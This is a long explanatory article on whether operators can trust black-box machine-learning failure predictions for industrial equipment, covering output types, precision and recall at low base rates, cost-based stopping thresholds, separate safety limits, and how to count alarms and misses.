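# Whether operators can trust black-box failure predictions enough to shut down industrial equipment

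## What a failure prediction says and what an operator can do with it

Predictive maintenance means servicing a machine when measurements suggest it will soon need it. The older alternatives are to run equipment until it breaks or to service it on a fixed schedule. Maintenance makes up 15 to 60 percent of the cost of goods produced, depending on the industry, according to *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (Jamshidi, Kim and Arif, 2025), so operators have good reason to service only the machines that need it. Refineries, factories and power stations already record the vibration, temperature and pressure of their pumps, compressors and turbines. Machine-learning models search those records for signs of a coming breakdown.

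The operator is the person who decides whether the equipment keeps running, and the owner is the company that pays for the decision. The model usually advises the operator and does not control the equipment itself. Joint guidance on industrial AI from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, places predictive maintenance at the supervisory level of a plant. Software at that level reads archived sensor data and recommends work, while separate controllers open the valves and drive the motors. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023), a position paper, argues that the accuracy of the alerts matters much less than what operators do in response.

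### From sensor readings to a warning

In *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning*, Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict trouble in a pump at a petrochemical plant in Qatar. They used five sensor channels, each a stream of readings from one sensor, which recorded vibration, temperature, flow, pressure and electrical current once a minute. They divided the record into overlapping windows of 60 or 120 minutes, each starting one minute after the last, and calculated every channel's mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and slope in each window. The resulting 25 numbers were the model's only input. They paired each set of numbers with the pump's state 5, 15 or 30 minutes later, and a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) learned from these pairs which combinations tend to precede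 trouble. In use, the model takes the latest window and outputs either "normal" or "early warning".

Larger systems follow the same steps with far more data. Poland, Ravi and Helian (2026), in *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance*, used 81 channels on each of 72 machines in nine factories. Some channels were read 50 times a second and others once every 30 seconds. Their system condenses each hour into 324 numbers, four per channel, which describe both the centre and the spread of the readings. The spread matters because wear may widen it before the average moves. The system takes thirty days of these hourly summaries and predicts whether at least one confirmed fault will occur in the next 7, 14 or 30 days.

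Raw readings can mislead, because a compressor that runs hot may be failing or may simply be working harder on a warm afternoon. Ma, Flanigan and Bergés (2026), in *Grounding Time-Series Foundation Models in Digital Twin Topology for Predictive Maintenance*, point out that a single reading can shift considerably between operating regimes, which are the ranges of load, speed, temperature and material in which equipment runs. The relations between channels follow from how the parts connect and stay comparatively steady. In their tests of five general-purpose time-series models on turbofan-engine data, models that processed the channels jointly did substantially better than models that processed each one alone, especially where the engines ran in several regimes.

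Before a model can learn from past failures, someone has to decide what counted as a failure. Poland and colleagues accepted a fault only when two of three records agreed: the operators' logs, the fault codes from the machine's controller, and the maintenance reports. Experts reviewed the unclear cases. Alghtus and colleagues used a much looser definition. They labelled as "early warning" any moment when a reading was above the 95th percentile of its own history but below the engineering limit, which for vibration meant anything between 1.65 and 5.00 millimetres per second. A model trained on these labels predicts unusual readings, because the labels don't show whether the pump would have broken down.

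Working fleets produce few complete records of machines running to failure because crews repair most machines first. Some developers therefore train models only on data from healthy operation. They usually use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs readings accurately only when they resemble its healthy training data, so an alarm goes off when the reconstruction error passes a threshold. *Assesing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of helicopter engines, describes a simple method of setting the threshold at a high percentile of the error on the training data. Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, first subtract the effect of operating conditions, then raise an alarm only if the error persists.

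This approach needs no examples of failure, but someone still has to confirm that the machine was healthy when the training data were recorded. In *Improving Anomaly Detection in Industrial Time Series* (2025), industry experts marked the periods when a steam turbine was running normally. If a slow fault were already developing during a period marked as normal, an autoencoder would learn the fault as part of normal behaviour.

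### Three outputs and what each leaves open

Pashami and colleagues distinguish between anomalies, faults and failures. An anomaly is a significant departure from normal behaviour, a fault is a departure beyond what the equipment's specification permits, and a failure is a fault that permanently disrupts the machine's function. But *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, a survey by Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024) with the same main title as the Pashami paper, describes anomaly detection as determining whether a fault occurred, which treats anomalies as faults. An operator who sees "anomaly" on a screen therefore has reason to ask the vendor which meaning applies.

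An anomaly score measures how far a machine's present readings depart from its own history or from those of similar machines. Poland and colleagues stress that the score describes the present. Unusual use or weather can raise it as easily as a worn bearing can. The score doesn't include a failure date and usually doesn't identify a component. It also isn't a probability, so a score of 8 need not mean twice the risk of a score of 4.

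The second kind of output is the probability that a failure will occur within a set period, called the prediction horizon. Horizons range from five minutes for the Qatari pump to the three months that Pashami and colleagues report from a project on the air systems of city buses. This output is the easiest of the three to weigh against the cost of a stop. But a 20% chance of failure within 30 days doesn't show whether the danger is greatest tomorrow or in the fourth week, or what would break. The figure can also be taken literally only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the cases given a 20% probability do fail.

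Operators often receive less information than the model computes. Poland and colleagues' system produces a separate probability for each hour of the forecast, 720 in total for 30 days, and then uses a threshold to reduce these to "normal" or "abnormal". Someone chose that threshold, and a higher one would give fewer false alarms but more missed failures. An operator who sees only the label cannot tell whether a case barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it.

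Remaining useful life is the operating time, or the number of cycles, left before failure. "End of life" may also mean the point at which the machine no longer meets its specification, which can come well before a breakdown. Jamshidi and colleagues call remaining useful life the most widely used type of prediction in the field. It looks like the most informative output, but it is also the hardest to get right. Pashami and colleagues note that identical machines under similar conditions wear out at different times, and that checking a forecast means waiting for the machine to reach its end. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) adds that not knowing how hard the plant will run the machine from now on causes error that no sensor can remove. A prediction of "12 days" therefore needs a range. An operator can plan a repair for next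 week if the plausible range is 11 to 13 days, but the same prediction is close to useless for planning if the range is 2 to 40.

### Two senses of "black box"

A black-box model turns sensor readings into an output in a way the user cannot follow. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, this may be because the calculation is too complicated for any human to understand, as with most deep neural networks, or because a company keeps it secret. Both can be true of the same model.

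A secret model may be quite simple inside. Rudin's main example, from outside industry, is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. By her account, it is no more accurate than three short rules about age and past crimes. Plant owners can use contracts to reduce some of this secrecy, although no contract will make a deep network easy to follow. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose a product's AI features, and to demand notice when a vendor finds signs that its AI can give improper advice.

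People disagree about how complex a model must be to count as a black box. Alghtus and colleagues describe their pump method as interpretable. An engineer can read its 25 inputs, but the combined vote of its trees is harder to follow, and Rudin counts random forests among the more complex classifiers. She also doubts that complexity adds much accuracy when the inputs are already meaningful quantities. In her work on failures of New York's electrical grid, algorithms run on a fixed data set differed in performance by at most 1%, and the most accurate predictors were simple ones. It is less clear whether this holds for dozens of channels of raw vibration data.

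When a prediction comes without reasons, the operator loses a way to combine it with other knowledge. Suppose a technician replaced a seal this morning and no sensor registered it. The risk has presumably fallen, but the operator can't tell by how much without knowing whether the seal had anything to do with the warning. Rudin describes the same difficulty for judges, who must combine a score with the seriousness of the current crime, which the score leaves out. Attribution methods, which divide a model's output among its inputs, try to supply part of the missing information.

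### Right alarms, false alarms and misses

An alarm is false if the machine, left running, would not have failed within the horizon. An operator who stops the machine and replaces a part may therefore never learn whether the alarm was false. A missed failure is a failure that no timely alarm preceded. Whether an alarm is timely depends on its lead time, the interval between a correct alarm and the failure it predicted. Ten minutes may be enough to start a standby pump, but it is not enough to get a new rotor.

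Counts from the Qatari pump show how the common measures differ. The counts come from the random forest with a 60-minute window and a five-minute horizon. "Trouble" here means the early-warning state, which is milder than a failure.

| | Trouble followed | No trouble followed |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alarm | 27 | 18 |
| Model raised no alarm | 12 | 101 |

The base rate is the share of periods followed by a failure within the horizon. If we use trouble as a proxy for failure, the base rate is 39 of 158 cases, or 25%. Recall is the share of failures that the model predicted in time, 27 of 39, or 69%. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy periods in which the model raised an alarm, 18 of 119, or 15%. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, 27 of 45, or 60%.

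Recall and precision are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, the 27 correctly predicted failures. Recall divides that number by all failures, and precision divides it by all alarms. An operator facing an alarm needs the precision, but brochures and papers often lead with recall. Alghtus and colleagues do so because, they argue, a missed detection poses a greater operational risk than a false alarm.

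A base rate is hard to interpret without its time horizon, because a failure is more likely over a longer period. In the 30-day data of Poland and colleagues, a confirmed fault followed roughly 26 to 27% of the windows.

### What the operator can do

An alarm leaves the operator with five broad choices:

- run on, perhaps with closer watch on the readings;
- inspect the machine, if possible while it is still running;
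- reduce the load, which may slow the damage at the price of some output;
- stop at the next convenient time, such as a planned pause in production;
- stop now.

The convenient time to stop a machine depends on many things that no sensor measures. Pashami and colleagues observe that to repair a wind turbine, a company needs the spare part, transport to the site, a free crew and suitable weather. With a few weeks' notice, a company with several factories can shift production to another site. The plant's layout also matters. At the plant in *Improving Anomaly Detection in Industrial Time Series*, steam can pass through a dedicated valve when the turbine is out of service, so stopping the turbine need not cut off the steam supply.

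Engineers used graded responses of this kind long before machine learning. The international vibration standard ISO 20816-3, which India adopted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Mechanical Vibration* (2024), sorts machines into four zones by how strongly they vibrate. For a machine above 300 kilowatts on a rigid base, zone C runs from 4.5 to 7.1 millimetres per second. A machine in this zone is unfit for long-term continuous operation but may generally run for a limited period until there is a suitable opportunity for repair. The standard also sets ALARM limits and higher TRIP limits. At the ALARM limit, operation can generally continue while staff look for the cause. Past the TRIP limit, they must reduce the vibration or shut the machine down immediately.

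Both limits apply to values that instruments have already measured. A model's alarm, by contrast, may come while every reading is within bounds; the vibration of the Qatari pump stayed well below its critical limit throughout. The standard's advice to keep running while investigating is a sensible starting point for such an alarm, but it was written for measured vibration, and the standard gives no guidance on forecasts.

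A safety trip is an automatic stop by a separate protection system when a measured value passes a set limit. It doesn't depend on an estimate of future risk, and it has its own rules. A prediction is useful because it can come earlier, while the operator still has time to choose among the five responses. Because it comes earlier, it may also be a false alarm about a machine that is running well.

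### An invented example: ten gas compressors

Suppose an owner runs ten gas compressors and has bought a black-box model that reports "alarm" or "no alarm" for each one every week, with a prediction horizon of seven days. A machine-week is one compressor observed for one week. All the figures are invented, and the base rate is deliberately far lower than in the two real data sets above.

| Input (invented) | Value |
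|---|---|
| Base rate: machine-weeks in which a failure follows within seven days | 0.5% |
| Recall: share of those weeks that the model flags | 90% |
| False-positive rate: share of healthy weeks that the model flags | 2% |
| Cost of stopping a compressor | €200,000 |
| Additional cost of repairing a fault caught in time | €100,000 |
| Total cost of a failure in service | €1,000,000 |

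## Working out how likely a failure must be before stopping pays

When the model raises an alarm on one of the ten invented compressors, the operator must choose whether to stop the machine or keep it running. Stopping costs money even if the machine is sound, while a failure during running costs far more than stopping, and running without a failure costs nothing. The stopping threshold is the probability of failure at which the two choices cost the same on average. It depends only on these costs, so the owner can work it out before any alarm.

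### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the compressor will fail within the model's seven-day horizon. The amounts below are invented and in thousands of euros. If the operator stops the machine, the owner pays 200 for the stop. With probability p there is a fault to repair, which costs another 100, so stopping costs 200 + 100p on average. If the operator runs on, the owner pays 1,000 with probability p and otherwise nothing, which averages 1,000p. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

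200 + 100p < 1,000p

Subtracting 100p from both sides leaves 200 < 900p, so p must exceed 200/900, or 22.2%. At a probability of 15%, stopping would cost 215 on average and continuing to run would cost 150, so the operator should keep the compressor running. At 30%, stopping would cost 230 on average and continuing would cost 300, so the operator should stop it.

For any machine, the same steps give

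stopping threshold = cost of the stop ÷ (cost of a failure − cost of the early repair)

The threshold also follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Stopping for a false alarm wastes 200. Missing a failure wastes 700, because the failure costs 1,000 and a timely stop and repair would have cost 300. Dividing the cost of a false alarm by the sum of the two gives 200/(200 + 700), which is again 22.2%. Developers often leave a model's cut-off at 50% by default, according to *Comparison of threshold tuning methods for predictive monitoring* (von Stackelberg, Goedhart and colleagues, 2024). That setting is the cheapest only if the two errors cost the same.

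The answer moves a long way when the costs change:

| Change to the invented example | Stopping threshold |
|---|---|
| No change | 22.2% |
| A failure in service costs €5 million | 4.1% |
| The stop can wait for a slack period and costs €40,000 | 4.4% |
| The crew replaces the suspect part even if it is sound | 30.0% |
| The repair prevents only 70% of the failures | 31.7% |

With a €5 million failure and a €40,000 stop together, the threshold falls to 0.8%.

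The basic calculation assumes that the stop prevents the failure. A black-box alarm may not identify the failing part, so a crew can open the compressor, find nothing and restart it with the fault still inside. If repairs prevent only 70% of the failures, stopping a machine that is about to fail saves 630 on average instead of 900, so the threshold rises to 31.7%.

The calculation also assumes that the owner knows the costs. Failures vary in cost, and the calculation uses their average. Suppose nine failures in ten cost €500,000 and the tenth costs €5.5 million. The average is still €1 million and the threshold is still 22.2%, but the rare expensive failure accounts for more than half of that average. An owner who has seen only ordinary failures would enter €500,000 and get a threshold of 50%. If a single loss of €5.5 million would bankrupt the owner, there is good reason to stop at probabilities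 well below 22.2%, because a threshold based on average cost ignores whether the company can survive the worst case.

Often the operator has already decided to stop and only needs to choose when. Suppose a slack period begins in three days, when a stop will cost €40,000 instead of €200,000. Waiting saves €160,000. But if the compressor fails first, the owner pays €1 million instead of the €140,000 that a stop and repair in the slack period would have cost, a loss of €860,000. Waiting is cheaper on average as long as the probability of failure before the slack period is below 160/860, or 18.6%, so the operator needs a probability for the first three days as well as one for the whole week.

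### What belongs in each cost

Only costs that differ between stopping now and continuing to run matter. If the owner has to take the compressor out of service next week for other work, stopping now may replace that shutdown, in which case only the extra expense of stopping early counts.

The cost of a stop starts with lost output, minus whatever a standby machine or stored product can replace. Any expenses the owner saves by stopping should also be subtracted. A grounded aircraft burns no fuel, so *ROC-based Business Case Analysis for Predictive Maintenance* (Koops, 2018) counts the lost contribution (revenue minus variable costs). Restarting a machine can add wear as its parts heat up again, and a production line may produce scrap until it settles. A needless stop may also make operators less likely to trust the next alarm.

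Replacing a part early throws away the life left in it. In *Age and Condition-Based Preventive Replacement Timing for Periodic Aircraft Maintenance Checks* (2021), Freeman, van Kessel and Verhagen, two of whom worked for the airline KLM, studied air compressors on wide-body aircraft. They estimated that a compressor lasts 13,310 flight hours on average if the airline waits for it to fail. Under their cheapest scheme of early replacement, the average is 10,639 hours, so the airline gives up a fifth of the compressor's service life.

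A failure costs more than a planned repair partly because it damages other parts. When one of these compressors overheats past a critical point, its air bearing becomes unstable and ruins the rotor, bearings and housing. A crew that catches the overheating early replaces only the parts that cause it. Freeman and colleagues used repair logs from several airlines to estimate that repairs cost an average of $10,000 before failure and $25,000 after it. They rescaled both figures, so the ratio is more informative than the amounts, and they left out the costs of delays and cancelled flights.

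Those omissions can be larger than the repair itself. Koops lists typical costs for a failed aircraft engine, based on earlier work by Batalha (2012):

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Inspection that exposes a false alarm | $200 |
| Workshop visit after a failure | $12,000 to $120,000 |
| Replacing the engine away from base | $100,000 after a failure on the ground, $250,000 in flight |
| Lost contribution while the aircraft stands idle | $266,000 after a failure on the ground, $372,000 in flight |
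| Secondary damage after a failure in flight | $500,000 |

When equipment fails in flight, the workshop bill is at most a tenth of the total cost. An owner who counts only repair invoices will therefore set the probability threshold for stopping much too high. This figure comes from aviation, so the owner of a gas compressor has to estimate the total from their own production records, contracts and past breakdowns. The estimate should include late-delivery penalties, clean-up and urgent freight.

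Spare parts affect the cost of both a failure and a stop. In *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023) include the cost of storage when a part is ordered too early, and the cost of every hour the machine stands idle waiting for the part when it is ordered too late. If a new rotor takes months to arrive, a failure without a spare in stock may cost far more than the average in the owner's books. A stop may also cost far more than average if the crew opens the machine and then has to wait for the part.

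### Why possible injury needs its own limit

Adding the price of an injury to the cost of a failure can leave the stopping threshold almost unchanged. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one compressor failure in 1,000 kills a worker and that the owner values a death at €5 million. The average cost of a failure rises from €1,000,000 to €1,005,000, and the threshold falls from 22.2% to 22.1%. An operator who follows it may keep the compressor running at a 20% chance of failure, accepting one chance in 5,000 that somebody dies within the week.

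A higher price would lower the threshold further, but the owner would still keep the money saved by running on, while the worker bears the danger and may not know about it. Governments put money values on small reductions in risk, for instance when they compare road schemes, but they do so for a public that both pays for the roads and uses them. An owner who makes the same calculation about a particular crew next to a particular machine is trading the crew's safety for the owner's savings.

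Airlines separate decisions about safety-critical failures from decisions about other failures. Freeman and colleagues explain that tasks that guard against safety-critical failures are mandatory and have fixed due dates. Their cost calculation covers only failures that are not critical to safety, where the airline can choose whether to act on a prediction. They still tell airlines to carry out a safety-risk assessment before adopting the method, because more frequent repairs can also create risks.

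An industrial owner can work in the same order, first ruling out every choice that exceeds a set limit on the danger to people, and only then comparing the costs of the rest. For a compressor whose failure could release gas near a crew, that may mean stopping at a failure probability far below 22.2%, or keeping people away from the machine while it runs.

### From one decision to an alarm setting

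An operator can compare a probability with the threshold directly. But the invented compressor model outputs only "alarm" or "no alarm", so whoever chooses the cut-off, the score at which the model raises an alarm, has to take the owner's costs into account then.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between misses and false alarms by plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off. It runs from the bottom-left corner, where the model never raises an alarm and operators run every machine until it breaks, to the top-right corner, where it always raises one and they service every machine whatever its condition. Random guesses lie on the diagonal between these corners. A good model's curve bends towards the top left, where recall is 100% and there are no false alarms. Engineers choose a position on the curve, called the operating point.

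Koops turns the curve into money by multiplying the cost of each outcome by how often it occurs. Leaving aside the price of the prediction system itself, the average cost per period is the sum of three products:

- base rate × recall × cost of a caught failure;
- base rate × (1 − recall) × cost of a missed failure;
- (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate × cost of a false alarm.

All figures in the compressor example are invented, and costs are per machine-week. A caught failure costs €300,000, a missed one €1,000,000 and a false alarm €200,000. The base rate of failure is 0.5%. The table compares the model as supplied, which has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, with a stricter cut-off that gives 70% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate.

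| Setting | False alarms | Caught failures | Missed failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | €0 | €0 | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| Model as supplied | €3,980 | €1,350 | €500 | €5,830 |
| Stricter cut-off | €995 | €1,050 | €1,500 | €3,545 |

Stopping for every alarm at the supplied setting would cost the owner about €430,000 a year more across the ten compressors than using no model. The stricter setting would save about €757,000 a year, although it misses three times as many failures.

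This happens because only one machine-week in 200 is followed by a failure. An extra percentage point of false positives is therefore worthwhile only if it adds at least 57 points of recall, and moving from the stricter cut-off to the supplied one adds about 13. If 5% of machine-weeks were followed by a failure, about 5.4 points would be enough, and the supplied cut-off would be better. Koops states the general rule that rare failures and expensive false alarms call for a strict cut-off, while frequent failures and expensive misses call for a lax one.

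In Koops's example of turbine blades in aircraft engines, the cost of a false alarm matters most. When each false alarm forces a crew to remove the engine, the cheapest setting has a false-positive rate of 23% and a recall of 94%. When a $200 inspection can expose the false alarm, the cheapest setting is to always raise an alarm. A cheap inspection before the stop can therefore make the exact cut-off almost irrelevant. The dollar savings Koops reports are too large for the assumed failure rate, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact settings.

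A single cut-off may also be wrong for part of a machine's life. Freeman and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each of 26 routine checks, 1,500 flight hours apart, using records of about 570 failed compressors and 910 that were still working. New compressors rarely fail, and at the first three checks the cheapest policy was to ignore the model. After that, the best cut-off became steadily looser. Maintenance cost $1.62 per flight hour with the varying cut-offs, $1.73 with the best fixed one and $1.88 if the airline waited for failures. The ages and costs came from real records, but the authors made up the ROC curve based on their experience with other models, so the savings are only illustrative.

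Kamariotis and colleagues examine a common rule that replaces a component when its probability of failing before the next decision exceeds the cost of a planned replacement divided by the cost of a failure. The 30% row in the earlier table applies this rule to the compressor, for a crew that replaces the part in any case. They tested the rule on 2,000 simulated components and found that the best threshold was below that ratio for every combination of costs they tried. The rule covers only the next interval, so it leaves out the fact that a new component will need less maintenance for a while. A worn part will also need replacing soon anyway, so waiting mostly postpones the expense.

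For the compressors, the 22.2% threshold is probably too high if the fault is real and growing, because the owner will have to stop for it eventually. But it may be too low if another week of readings would show whether there is a fault at all, because the simple calculation leaves out the value of waiting.

To compare prediction methods, the same authors propose a metric, M. They divide the average maintenance cost over a component's life by the average length of that life. M is the fraction by which the result exceeds the cost with perfect foresight, so an M of 0.4 means 40% more. Freeman and colleagues put the cost with perfect foresight at $1.16 per flight hour, though that foresight covers only failures within the next 1,000 hours. On that basis, their varying settings score about 0.40 and waiting for failures scores 0.62. An advantage of M is that it depends on the decisions a model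 leads to. But it requires many records of components that ran until they failed. Even with 2,000 simulated records, the estimates remained noticeably uncertain, and few plants have anything like that many.

An owner with a shorter record can try each cut-off on past data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) does this for models that would otherwise use a default cut-off of 50%, counting a missed failure as 50 times as costly as a false alarm. This method works even if the scores are not accurate probabilities, but the past data must resemble the plant's future operation.

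Which model to buy can depend on how much a false alarm costs relative to a missed fault. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) compares several fault detectors on windows of sensor data. The detector it proposes is cheaper than the strongest alternative only if a false alarm costs more than about half as much as a missed faulty window. The calculation adds up costs window by window, whereas a plant's costs depend mainly on when the first alarm comes.

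### Cheap checks and costly alerts

The truck maker Scania has released two data sets that assign costs to prediction errors. In the older one, which covers air-pressure systems, a false alarm costs 10 and a missed failure costs 500, according to *A Cost-Sensitive Transformer Model for Prognostics Under Highly Imbalanced Industrial Data* (2024). With those costs, a truck should go to the workshop once its probability of failure exceeds 10/510, or about 2%.

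*SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) describes the newer data set, which covers an engine part that Scania doesn't name, and gives a more detailed cost table drawn up by the company's experts. Trucks fall into five classes by how close they are to failure. A needless or premature workshop check costs between 7 and 10 units. Missing a failing truck, or warning too late, costs between 200 and 500, because the truck may break down on the road or the customer may have to rearrange its transport.

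Of the 5,045 trucks in the test set, 142 were close to failure. Under the cost table, checking no trucks would cost 56,100 units, and treating every truck as about to fail would cost 49,671. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) reports a cost of 37,733, the lowest of the four studies it compares. Its model missed 14 of the 142 trucks close to failure but flagged 3,147 of the 4,903 healthy ones, and these needless checks make up 82% of its cost. One of the earlier studies it lists had a cost of 49,671, the same as treating every truck as about to fail.

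The best model saves about a quarter compared with checking every truck. Dimidov and colleagues concede that so many false alarms make predictive maintenance almost the same as routine servicing. The price of 7 to 10 units per check also holds only if the workshops have room, which is doubtful when the model flags two-thirds of the fleet. Scania altered the repair rates before releasing the data, so the saving on its real trucks could be larger or smaller.

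The same arithmetic gives absurd results when a model has no skill. In *Threshold Selection for Classification Models in Prognostics*, Deo, Desai and colleagues (2024) of the engine maker Cummins studied a model that predicts failures of exhaust sensors. A method that weighs the costs of errors set the cut-off at zero, which meant replacing every sensor, and they rejected this as impractical. Their counts suggest that the model itself was the problem, because at the original cut-off it flagged 40% of the healthy sensors but only 7% of those that went on to fail. Changing the cut-off was therefore the wrong remedy. Adjusting it for each engine raised precision from 4.1% to 9.3%, but picking sensors at random would have done better, since about 20% of all the sensors in the sample failed.

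Each alert at ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, takes a lot of work to handle, and engineers there made the opposite choice from Scania's. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to predict failures of GPUs, the processors that run AI models. After an alert, staff move the running jobs to other machines, run diagnostics and stress tests, and inspect the hardware. If they find nothing, they return the machine to service or keep it under observation.

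For offline tests, the system was tuned to balance precision and recall. For remapping failures, a type of memory fault, 61% of its warnings were right and it caught 42% of the failures. A competing neural network caught 88%, but only 34% of its warnings were right. For live use, the system was tuned further towards precision, and its cut-off was set to give the highest precision that still met a minimum recall. It also kept only the first alert for each machine in any 48 hours. During one month on more than 10,000 GPUs, it raised 50 alerts, and engineers confirmed 40 of them.

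A precision of 80% is reassuring to the people acting on the alerts, but it doesn't prove that ByteDance chose the cheapest setting. On cost alone, requiring every alert to be at least 80% likely to be right would make sense only if a false alert cost four times as much as a missed failure. But the 80% is an average across 50 alerts, and some may have been much less likely to be right than others. A strict cut-off could also make sense if engineers were scarce, because time spent on a false alert is not available for a real fault. Sun and colleagues publish neither the cost of an alert nor the number of missed failures, which the company keeps confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a looser setting would have saved more.

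## Checking the model's record of alarms and misses

The model for the ten invented compressors raises an alarm before 90% of failures and in only 2% of healthy machine-weeks. More than four in five of its alarms would be false, even though both figures sound good and a vendor could report them honestly.

### Why a good test result can mean mostly false alarms

At the invented base rate of 0.5%, 10,000 machine-weeks contain 50 that precede a failure.

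| Invented example | Failure follows within seven days | No failure follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Of the 244 alarms, 45 are right, so precision is 18.4%. The model flags 90% of failing weeks and only 2% of healthy ones, but there are so many more healthy weeks that false alarms far outnumber correct ones. If the developer had tested on 5,000 failing weeks and 5,000 healthy ones, the same model would have flagged 4,500 of the failing weeks and 100 of the healthy ones, for a precision of 97.8%.

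Odds make it easy to move from one base rate to another. Before any alarm, the odds of failure are 1 to 199. An alarm multiplies them by recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 90/2 or 45, which gives odds of 45 to 199, or a probability of 18.4% again. To reach the 22.2% at which a stop is justified, an alarm would have to multiply the odds by about 57, which at the same recall requires a false-positive rate just under 1.6% instead of 2%. A base rate of 0.63% instead of 0.5% would also raise the probability to 22.2%. An owner who doesn't know the base rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point therefore can't tell whether this model's alarms justify a stop.

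Sánchez and colleagues got a very similar result with their autoencoder on FD001, a set of simulated turbofan-engine records from NASA. The model flagged 98.1% of the anomalous windows. Its specificity, the share of healthy windows in which it raised no alarm, was 96.6%. But only 19.6% of the windows it flagged were anomalous, because anomalous windows made up just 0.8% of the total. If half the windows had been anomalous, that figure would have been about 97% with the same detection rate and specificity.

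They accept this precision because a missed fault in an aircraft engine can be catastrophic, and because they want an alert to prompt an expert review, not a shutdown. That argument doesn't apply to a shutdown that costs €200,000. They also label the last 10% of each engine's life as degraded but report that 0.8% of windows were anomalous, without explaining the difference. If the share had been 10%, the same recall and specificity would have given a precision of 76%.

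Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, hides the problem. A program that never raises an alarm is right in 99.5% of the compressor weeks, while the invented model is right in 98.0%. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, criticise accuracy for this reason and prefer the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It equals 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing, whatever the base rate. That makes it useful for comparing models, but it also means an operator can't use it to work out how many alarms will be right. Trivial rules are also useful for comparison. Alghtus and colleagues compared their pump model with one rule that always predicts "normal" and another that predicts no change.

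Low precision is familiar in working plants. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing monitoring systems in the process industry detect most faults, but analysts consider fewer than 20% of the alarms informative. These alarms come largely from limits that analysts set for each component, so machine learning didn't create the problem. Faulty cables and sensors cause some of the alarms.

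### Counting failures instead of windows

If a model makes a prediction every minute with a seven-day horizon, each failure produces 10,080 windows that count as preceding it. A recall of 90% of windows could mean that the model caught nine failures in ten and missed the tenth entirely, or that it caught every failure but started each warning about 17 hours late. The difference matters to operators because in the first case one breakdown in ten comes without warning.

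Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass (2026), in *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment*, count failures. An autologistic model estimates the probability of failure from recent readings and from its own recent estimates, which keeps the probability from jumping about. They trained theirs on 17 simulated refrigerators and tested it on ten others, which had 59 failures between them. An alarm is on whenever the probability is at or above a threshold, and they score it as follows:

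- A failure counts as detected if an alarm starts before it and continues without a break until it happens.
- Lead time runs from the start of that unbroken alarm to the failure.
- A false alert is a stretch of alarm with no failure within the horizon, and it counts once, however long it lasts.

By this count, the model detected 36 of the 59 failures and raised 24 false alerts. After being adjusted to each refrigerator, it detected 54 and raised 13 false alerts.

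A high AUROC does not guarantee that a model will detect most failures. On refrigerator T01, the unadjusted model had an AUROC above 0.80, which suggests that it separated risky moments from safe ones quite well, but it detected only two of the six failures and raised seven false alerts. On T10, its AUROC was 0.526, hardly better than guessing, yet it detected three of six failures.

The definitions have gaps that an owner should close before using them in a contract. An alarm that starts one minute before the breakdown counts as a detection, but one that runs for four days and stops an hour too early does not. An alarm that never switched off would detect all 59 failures and add only one false alert for each healthy stretch between them, even if that stretch lasted for months. A record should therefore also give the total time each machine spent under alarm.

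Repeated alarms can change the score a great deal. Suppose the compressor model flags the same healthy machine four weeks in a row. Benamirouche and colleagues would count one false alert if the alarm stayed on throughout, but *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* uses a far stricter rule.

That 2026 paper deals with experimental fusion reactors, in which the plasma can suddenly collapse. It counts at most one alarm per collapse as correct and treats every late or duplicate alarm as false. A model that warned five times of one collapse would have a precision of 20%. For the compressors, it makes sense to count two alarms separately only if the operator would have to decide twice whether to shut down.

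Counts of false positives can be impossible to interpret without a rule for grouping anomalous values into alarms. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (Rossi, Mariani and Riganelli, 2025) tested an anomaly detector on eight simulated faults in a ship's compressed-air system. At the loosest threshold, the detector produced between 135 and 633 false positives per scenario, all before the fault had begun. Each false positive was a single anomalous value, so 633 of them could mean hundreds of interruptions for the crew or one long one. Stricter thresholds removed most of the false positives, but at some settings the detector no longer predicted the failure.

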